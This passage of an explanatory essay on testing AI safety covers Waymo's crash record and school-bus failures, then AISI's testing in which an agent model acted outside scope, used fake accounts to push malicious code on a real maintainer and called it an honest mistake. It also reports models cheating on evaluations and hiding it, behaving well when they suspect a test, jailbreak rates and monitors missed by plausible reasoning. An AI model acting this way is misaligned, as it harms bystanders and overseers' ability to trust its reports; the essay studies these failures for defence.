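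Chen and colleagues propose using the record to look for failures that have no benchmark yet. Developers could train a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI systems from what they knew about the previous one, and check its predictions against failures discovered since. The model would probably be best at predicting failures that resemble those in the record.

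## Failures of deployed systems after testing and correction

Waymo's driverless taxis are the closest real counterpart to the delivery robot. They carry passengers on public streets, and the company keeps changing their software while they are in service. By the end of March 2026 they had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. These miles come from real use, so the evidence doesn't depend on how closely a test yard resembles the street.

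### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts every crash, regardless of fault. It reports 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. EVwire, a trade newsletter, gives these reductions as 45, 306 and 707 fewer crashes, respectively. Dividing each number by the corresponding percentage gives roughly how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have.

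| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | about 862 | about 155 |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the fleet's crash rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, that interval corresponds to a reduction of between about 82% and 99%.

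The human figure is the part open to dispute. Waymo analyses its own record, and the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But even at the end of that range least favourable to Waymo, the human benchmark for serious crashes would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage. Minor crashes are harder to compare because human drivers often don't report them, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

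The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also concludes that these cars crash less often than people. However, its publication *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a gap in the public data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

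So the mileage is good evidence for a bound on the rate of injury crashes on the kinds of street where the cars have been driving. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only two or three over this distance at the national average. Even with no deaths, 220.6 million miles would fall short of the 275 million required in RAND's calculation. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would cover the remaining miles in about 14 weeks, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

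Waymo's cars also drove these miles on many versions of the software. Suppose Waymo installs a new version. Based on the human rate of serious crashes, it would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that the new version is safer than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks. Showing that the new version is as safe as Waymo's past record would take about 220 million such miles, or more than a year. A version five times as dangerous as its predecessors would have about a 39% chance of driving the first 14 million miles without a serious crash. If Waymo updates the software often, it can therefore show that its cars are safer than human drivers without knowing whether the latest update made them more dangerous.

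The Waymo (2025) release notes describe the company's safety data as a "living dataset", to which it adds new crashes and new ways of analysing them. Waymo keeps old versions available for download, so outsiders can check whether an improvement comes from changes to the cars or to the method.

These figures don't rule out a Waymo car hitting a child, and one did outside a school in Santa Monica. According to a news report on Waymo's first 170 million miles, a preliminary investigation found that the car was travelling at about 17 miles an hour when it braked. Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 by impact, and the child reported only minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. To apply Christiano's definition of a catastrophe, the investigators would have to determine whether the car's sensors showed enough for it to have slowed sooner, which can't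 be determined from the crash statistics.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop arm, and that the company had already improved the software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October.

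The same failure was occurring in Austin, Texas, where the school district had counted 19 illegal passes in the school year by 20 November. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already installed by 17 November. The district continued to report violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

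Nineteen passes in three months is about one every five days. At that rate, if a correction had no effect, there would be only about a 6% chance of two weeks of school without a pass, so a company can quickly find out whether it has corrected a failure this common. The first corrections here either had not removed the failure or had removed only some of its triggers. What a parent would call one kind of failure, passing a stopped school bus, may be several kinds in the software, much as the rings of stones were in KataGo's games. A car's sensors receive different input when it comes out of a driveway beside the bus than when it approaches the bus head-on.

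The failures came to light because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, which let the district check Waymo's cars without relying on the company. The passes injured nobody, so they did not add to the crash statistics. A fleet can therefore have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. A car that doesn't recognise a stop arm may also log the pass as ordinary driving, which would make the failure hard to find in the company's own data.

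### An attack on a real software project

Language-model agents have no public usage record comparable to a taxi's mileage, and they can do far more varied things than a taxi. One of their best-documented failures occurred while outsiders were testing a model already in use. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well several models could hack, using exercises in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking were off.

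The UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in its cybertesting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope, on the real internet, in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 19 such actions across ten of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

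In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target took software from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and picked a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a change containing malicious code. It pressed the maintainer to accept the change, using fake accounts and email. When another developer looked at the code and warned that it was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the code back. It stopped only when it ran out of its allotted text. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

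In some of the exercises, the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway in seven of the ten runs with this flaw. The mistake accidentally tested whether the model would respect a limit that prevented it from succeeding. This was a better test than most planned ones because the obstacle was real.

### What the tests before release had found

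Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the report published at the model's release, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. The card still rates the model's overall behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and better than that of nearly all other Claude models.

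There had been similar warning signs with the predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that it appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, but that it sometimes used worrying means to get around obstacles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use, because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

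The testers already knew about this kind of failure, but they had no measure of how far Mythos 5 would take it against an outsider. The comparison with Opus 4.8 proved a poor guide. When AISI later built scenarios around the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Part of that gap may come from the test, since Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it filled its memory, which ended 153 of its 200 runs early. But two models with similar average scores can evidently differ a great deal on one serious kind of failure.

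### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes how AISI repeated the attack safely. When an agent's session grows too long for its memory, the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from that. AISI took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. It then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. A second model simulated the internet, so nothing the agent did could reach anyone.

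With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25.

Anyone who had tested the model by asking it questions would have recorded a pass. The same split appeared in six of the seven models compared, including models from OpenAI. In some of them, it narrowed or vanished when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic's reward-hacking model had also behaved well in chats and badly in agentic tasks, but in that case the researchers had deliberately caused the misbehaviour.

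Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was part of the exercise, but its reasons were bad. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it cited the year being 2026, which was the actual year. AISI classified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, though they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

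### Why the newer models' results are hard to read

AISI next wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target and earlier attempts that had failed. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason the models wrote down when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
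|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
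| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have clean records here, but the records mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A model that holds back for that reason may attack when attacking is easier, and a more capable successor will find it easier more often. OpenAI's next two models in the table reached 7% and then 32%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the 32% result from tests run before the model's release, so in that case a test based on a failure caught in one company's model caught the same failure in another company's model.

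Opus 5.5's clean record looks better because the model usually wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful. But AISI cautioned that the newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they suspected their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both rates were much higher for its successors. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improved behaviour.

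If the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1% on its rate of misbehaviour in scenarios like these. Each scenario ran three times, so if repetitions tend to turn out alike, the limit is closer to 3%. If Opus 5.5 also recognised nine runs in ten as alignment tests, and recognition alone was enough to make it behave, only the other 30 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The limit would then rise to 10%, which is still well below Mythos 5's 60%, so some improvement would be likely. If it recognised every run, the results would set no upper limit, which is the case that Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers.

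A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack thinking that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools had returned fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% could therefore overstate how often it would attack in real use. The danger remains, though, because models also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated and attacked, and OpenAI has found models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work.

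More realistic tests would help with both problems, but the incident has made them harder to run. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in this kind of test. This protects bystanders but makes testers rely more on simulations, which the newest models are increasingly good at spotting. Developers also do not always wait for outside testing before releasing a model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without sending it to AISI first. The model later did well in the scenarios above, but users had it before AISI published its investigation.

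### A record does not pass to the next version

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs of AISI's scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's general-use Fable models became easier to talk into harmful answers between versions 5 and 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and, in a later round, Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model disguised each request both with a single persuasive rewording and through a search that tried many rewordings and developed those that came closest to working. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, found the answer harmful.

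| Successful attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search over many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 was a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was worse than both. Persuasion worked 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1. An operator who tested Fable 5 and then installed Fable 5.1 would have relied on a figure that was too low by a factor of 18.

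Some of the difference comes from how often the models answered. Fable 5 gave no answer to nearly half of the attempts, so those attempts could not produce a harmful one. Among attempts that drew an answer, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a modest gap. For persuasion, the same adjustment gave 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1, so the difference in answer rates does not explain why Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade.

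Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on requests that endanger children, where the search succeeded about half as often. But on requests about crime and fraud, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A correction may well have worked on the requests it targeted while something else in the same update weakened the model on others, though we can't tell from Franco's results which change had which effect.

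The later round used a newer attacking model, so Fable 5.1 may have faced a stronger attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change sound but its size uncertain. A stronger attacker should have done better everywhere, but the newer model did worse on child safety. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as writing the request in code, nearly 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, which is strong evidence about those two models. Franco did not repeat these attacks on Fable 5.1, and given the persuasion results, it would be unwise to assume that the 0.04% rate still holds.

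### Failures that the first search missed

Large numbers of real sessions help only if somebody notices the failures in them. After other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company later found that this search had left out a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January but was not discovered until August.

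Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one designed after the four were known may be better at finding them than at finding others.

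The incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million sessions is one in 120 million, but most of those sessions showed no sign of internet access, so they did not test for this failure. Sessions are also a less uniform unit than miles driven, since an agent session can be anything from a single question to days of work.

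Reviewers can also read a transcript and miss what is wrong with it. According to AISI's investigation, Anthropic found that its own monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of these earlier incidents, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look legitimate. The bus cameras in Austin avoided this problem by recording what the cars did.

Real use can reveal failures that no tester thought of, and it can show whether a correction has reduced a common one. But records of real use would include a catastrophe only after it had happened. Until then, observers have to learn from cases that ended well, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with the system. In AISI's incident, the last safeguards between the malicious code and the project's users were a developer who read it and a maintainer who did not accept it.

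## Evidence from proofs, internal inspection and restricted designs

To extend the robot's clean record to streets it has never seen, its developers would need an equivalent of the theory of steel that engineers rely on for a bridge. Several lines of research try to provide one, and each requires the developers to trust something besides test results. This may be a specification of exactly what the system must never do, a model of how the world around the system behaves, or a probe, which is a tool that reads the system's internal state.

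### More help for the adversary

In 2018 Christiano, who had pointed out how quickly the search for new failures slows down, suggested that developers could give the adversary more information, prove mathematically that no input causes a catastrophe, or look inside the system to see how it reaches its decisions. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities against people, and less with honest mistakes such as misreading a reflection. As before, he assumed that the catastrophe checker, which he now called the overseer, would be much more capable than the system in training.

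Redwood Research's work on a story filter gives a rough estimate of how much the first kind of aid helps. A tool that highlighted influential words cut the contractors' average search time by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the final one. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, saving less than half the time yields less than one extra failure in the same time, and an adversary would need far more help than that.

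Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought an adversary with enough information might find every way a system could fail. But developers would also need a strong argument that it had found them all, which Shah considered very hard to get.

### Proving that no input causes a failure

Formal verification is an attempt to prove something about a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose one unit in the robot's network computes 2x − y, where x measures how dark the shape ahead is and y measures glare, and the robot brakes if the result is above 0.3. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the robot brakes for every combination in those ranges, including infinitely many that nobody has tried.

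The bounds get looser as they pass through a large network. If a later unit subtracts one number between 0.5 and 1.1 from another, the checker can only bound the difference between −0.6 and 0.6, even if the two numbers are always equal. It treats the numbers as if they could vary independently, so it includes combinations that no real input can produce. If no combination causes a failure, the system is safe throughout the range. If one does, the result is inconclusive because that combination may be impossible, and the checker has to split the problem into cases, such as whether each unit is active or inactive. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, although good tools rule out most of them in large groups.

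Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, using computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which again compared the tools on speed and on how well they handle larger problems. Networks in past rounds have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in even a small language model.

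The usual theorem about an image classifier is that small changes to one particular picture leave the answer unchanged. This covers a vast number of untested pictures, but they all look nearly the same as a tested one, so it doesn't cover pictures of a new street.

A theorem about new streets would need a specification of what the robot must do there. "The motor never exceeds walking pace" is easy to write as a condition on numbers, but "the robot never drives into a child" requires a definition of a child in terms of camera pixels. If the engineers had a reliable definition, they could build it into the robot.

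Shah thought the lack of a specification seemed to rule out verifying advanced AI. Christiano had agreed that it seemed so at first, but had suggested using a slow, trustworthy model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be too slow for everyday use, because developers would need it only while constructing the proof. Shah replied that verification methods assume quick and unlimited access to the specification, and that a proof might need orders of magnitude more queries than training had. Christiano answered that if the specification took somewhat more computation to run than the system, verification should take only somewhat more computation too. He added that the increase could be small if the property was easy to satisfy and the system's main task was hard to learn.

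The speed limit can be written as a specification. The main disagreement is over whether avoiding catastrophe can be too, and the competitions cannot settle it because their problems come with specifications already written.

### Looking inside the system

Christiano argues for internal inspection on the grounds that training makes a part of a system competent only if that part affects performance on the training examples. So if a system fails in a way that takes skill, such as deceiving its overseers over many steps, it must be using parts that were active in training, under conditions that lead it to use them for a harmful purpose. Developers could therefore look for those parts while the system processes ordinary training data, without guessing what would trigger the failure.

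Shah read this as assuming that a system cannot behave intelligently in situations unlike its training. Christiano said he did not mean that. He claimed only that a skill learned in training must have done something there, and said it may also work well elsewhere. Shah accepted the clarification but still thought inspection would add safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every possible failure in a form people understood.

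Mythos 5's attack on the software project fits Christiano's argument. The attack relied on programming and persuasion, which the model plainly used in training, and Anthropic had found internal signs that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive. But these skills also have harmless uses, so finding them does not reveal a defect. Inspectors also have to find what makes the model use these skills against an outsider, which may be a small and rarely active part of the network. The argument helps even less in the case of the robot and the glass door, because driving into something takes no skill.

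Christiano also warned against routinely training a system on whatever inspection reveals. Many rounds of this might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the others. Training on a behavioural test causes the same problem. If inspection reveals even one potential catastrophe, and the developers are at all unsure of their methods, Christiano would have them treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

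### Describing an input that nobody can produce

Some triggers are impossible to include in a test. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops an example of Christiano's based on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody had found the primes when the essay appeared. A system could behave well until they appeared in its input. An adversary could not set off this trigger without factoring the number, but someone might publish the primes after the system was in use.

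The adversary can still describe the trigger. In relaxed adversarial training, it submits a pseudo-input, a description such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer examines the system's internals and estimates two probabilities: that an input fitting the description will turn up in use, and that the system would then behave unacceptably. The training penalty is the product of the two, so estimates of 2% and 50% give a penalty of 1%. Unlikely triggers add little to the penalty, so developers do not need to decide in advance which situations the system should be able to handle.

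This moves most of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer, who has to predict what the system would do on an input that nobody can show it. According to Hubinger, the overseer would need to find out from the system's internals, among other things, what the system knows about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, how it would act in situations that nobody can create, and what goal it pursues, if it has one.

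The overseer should begin uncertain and stay uncertain about any system it cannot understand. An opaque system therefore fails by default, whereas in behavioural testing a system passes unless somebody catches it misbehaving. This approach works only if the overseer can verify that a safe system is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, because it requires a system that is competitive, not too hard to find and transparent enough for the overseer to be highly confident that it is safe. The proposal also risks circularity, because it builds the overseer partly from the system under examination, so a flaw in one may also be in the other. The essay sets out a research agenda but does not test any of it on a trained system. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without a good enough method of inspection.

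### Counting with an imperfect probe

A probe that makes mistakes can still be useful if developers know how often it makes them. Srivastava considers a probe that reports whether a hidden trigger is active inside the system. Let α₁ be the share of triggered cases in which the probe raises an alarm, and α₀ the share of other cases in which it does not. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that performs no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

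Suppose both shares are 90%, so γ is 0.8, and the probe raises an alarm in 14% of the robot's real deliveries. To estimate how often the trigger is present, the engineers subtract the 10% false-alarm rate and divide by γ. The answer is 0.04/0.8, or 5%.

They can then combine this figure with estimates of the average loss with and without the trigger. For an overall error of at most ε_R, with a probability of at most η of exceeding it, Srivastava gives a sufficient number of samples:

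m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) log(12/η).

With γ = 0.8 and both ε_R and η at 0.05, the engineers need about 62,000 samples (11,250 × 5.48) from testing and the same number from real use. To reduce the error to one in a million, they would need about 150 trillion of each.

The formula leaves out how rare the trigger is in testing, so it cannot be right in every case. If the trigger appears in one test in 100,000, there is a 54% chance that 62,000 tests contain no example of it, and the engineers then cannot learn how much harm it does. The mistake is in the proof's correction for the probe's errors, which does not account for how common the trigger is. The figure of 62,000 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of the number of tests needed, not a guarantee.

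Even with a corrected proof, the method would depend on two things that developers may not have. One is data from deployment. If people could also judge the outcomes of real deliveries, about 740 judged deliveries would be enough to estimate the average loss to the same precision without the probe. The probe is useful when engineers can collect real inputs but cannot judge the outcomes or do not want to wait for them.

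The estimate also requires an accurate figure for the probe's error rates. If the probe raises no alarm in 86% of ordinary cases instead of 90%, false alarms explain the entire 14% alarm rate, and the estimate drops from 5% to zero. Developers would probably measure the probe on planted defects. The result would then depend on how the defects were planted, as it did for Szablewski and colleagues, so an error of four percentage points would not be surprising.

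### A proof that survives retraining

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the learned part of a robot by putting a verified monitor between it and the motors. The monitor blocks any action the learned part proposes unless a proof shows that the action is safe. The engineers can then retrain the robot as often as they like without a new proof.

The proof depends on a model of the world. For example, a robot moving at v metres per second that can slow down by B metres per second every second needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 metres if B is 1.5, as it might be on dry pavement, but 2.25 metres if B is 0.5, as it might be on ice. A proof that assumed dry pavement would not guarantee that the robot could stop in time on ice.

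Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with a controller proven safe. At every step the system may take only actions that are safe under all the models its observations have not yet contradicted. The robot would keep 2.25 metres from every obstacle until its braking had ruled out ice. Fulton and Platzer also provide ways of changing a model, such as adding sensor noise, that update the controller and its proof to match.

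They prove that the system never enters an unsafe state, even while learning, if one of the candidate models is accurate and some permitted action is always available. This resembles the halving algorithm, except that the rules must be unanimous, so the robot can learn without making a dangerous mistake. In a simulation of one car following another, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method had 204. In a second simulation, a car had to get past another car at an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crossing. The method restored the full set of models when the task changed, and the robot would similarly have to consider ice again in each new street.

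The theorem assumes that the system has the correct positions of the obstacles. If the robot's cameras don't detect the child, the monitor will let the robot keep driving. Even with a proof about braking, the safety claim still depends on the list of models and on the robot's perception, which is the learned part that nobody knows how to specify.

When engineers have no equations for how the world behaves, they can try to learn a safety certificate along with the controller. A barrier function is one kind of certificate that assigns a number to every state. The number must be zero or more at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is positive, its rate of decrease must not exceed its current value, so it can approach zero but never cross it. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system never becomes unsafe.

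Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitored a running system, collected states that violated either the safety rule or a condition on the certificate, and retrained the controller and certificate networks on them. In their test, a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others initially avoided collisions 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states from actual collisions raised this to 96.61%. Including certificate violations raised it to 99.13% with fewer new training states, because the monitor detected these violations before a collision.

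But a certificate proves safety only if its conditions hold in every state. After the repair, the condition on how fast the number may fall held about 91% of the time, up from 45%. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the repaired controller is correct. The method is another loop of testing and correction, though it gets more information from each test.

### Consulting the most cautious plausible theory

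Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the engineers' list of models with a much larger set of theories about the world. Each theory predicts how likely each action is to cause harm. Averaging these predictions could hide a danger that appears in only one theory, so the method relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

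Bengio and colleagues rank theories from most to least probable and keep a theory in the plausible set if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true risk. This holds even if the world changes over time, as long as some theory describes how it changes.

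In their very small experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The 1,024 possible theories were equally likely at first, so 95% confidence in the bound requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. With α that low, a theory can block an action even if it is thousands of times less probable than its rivals. The agent was safe at very low values of α, but it rejected almost every action and earned little reward. At moderate values it did about as well as an agent that averaged the theories. Averaging also prevented all the explosions when the limit on acceptable risk was strict enough.

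The approach could help with one kind of underdetermination. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the harm detector records it. No evidence can distinguish them as long as the detector works. A small enough α keeps both in the set, so an agent that avoids whatever either theory calls harmful could avoid even a first act of tampering with the detector.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and the lower that theory's initial probability, the more cautious the agent has to be. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to compute the probabilities for a realistic world and how to keep an agent from exploiting errors in the computation. Like a learner that abstains, the system also needs something safe to do when it rejects every action.

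### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a planted backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it is impossible to detect. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see.

Their method grew out of a trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers in clock arithmetic but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the majority answer from 101 attempts is wrong only about 1% of the time. This works even if the program always gets the original sum wrong, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

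Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to a model that predicts a number from n measurements, when the true answer is close to a linear function, meaning one whose graph is flat. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender draws a line through it and picks two other points on the line, chosen so that each, taken alone, is a random draw from all possible inputs. An attacker who has tampered with the model's answers at and around the suspicious input has probably not tampered with its answers at these two points. The defender runs the model on both points, extrapolates from the two outputs to the original input, repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the results.

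The test record is very useful here because random tests can show that a model is accurate on most inputs, and the theorem turns that accuracy into a reliable answer on every input, including those an attacker chose. This holds however maliciously the attacker designed the model.

The conversion reduces accuracy. In the basic version, the model's errors on most inputs must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of measurements in each input. If the robot used twenty measurements to predict its stopping distance and the engineers wanted an answer within 40 centimetres, the model would have to be right to within a millimetre on most inputs. The true relationship between inputs and outputs must also have a simple form. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes small decision trees, and they assume the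 inputs follow a known distribution. There is no reason to think that the presence of a child is close to a linear function of a picture's pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

Attackers who can only tamper with training data are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who plants a trigger solely through the labels on training examples. The attack works only if a model can learn the trigger's rule from those labels during training, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a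 defender. The proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's parameters.

The defender's examples have to include inputs that set off the trigger, and a record of caught failures could help find those inputs. A developer who has caught the same kind of failure hundreds of times may be able to reconstruct its trigger. The robot company saw nine of its ten kinds of failure only once, so it has almost no evidence for reconstructing those nine triggers.

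### Limiting what the system can do

The robot's mechanical governor works whatever the network has learned. Designers of AI agents try to get a similar guarantee by restricting which actions an agent can take. The restriction only has to detect forbidden actions, not the attacks or defects that cause them.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such restrictions with other defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. Filters try to find and remove the hidden instructions. Restrictive designs leave the text unchanged but either limit the agent to actions that fit the user's request or stop untrusted text from influencing sensitive actions. The paper tested ten defences, first with prepared attacks and then with an automated attacker that revised its attempts after seeing which succeeded.

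With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, one filter stopped every prepared attack but let through 28% of the revised ones. Two other filters let through 15% and 33% of revised attacks, while two of the restrictive designs let through 6.4% and 7.7%. The gap between filters and restrictive designs was largest when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. On those tasks, about half of the revised attacks succeeded against the three filters, while three of the restrictive designs kept the rate at 11% or less. The attacker had only six rounds of revision, so these figures don't show how well a more persistent attacker could do.

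The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. On four of the five models, the most effective design reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. Two others reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Designs that track where information comes from can resist any rewording of an attack, but only if their rules about permitted actions are correct. The safety claim therefore depends on this specification, which is much easier to write for "pay only the people the user named" than for "do nothing harmful".

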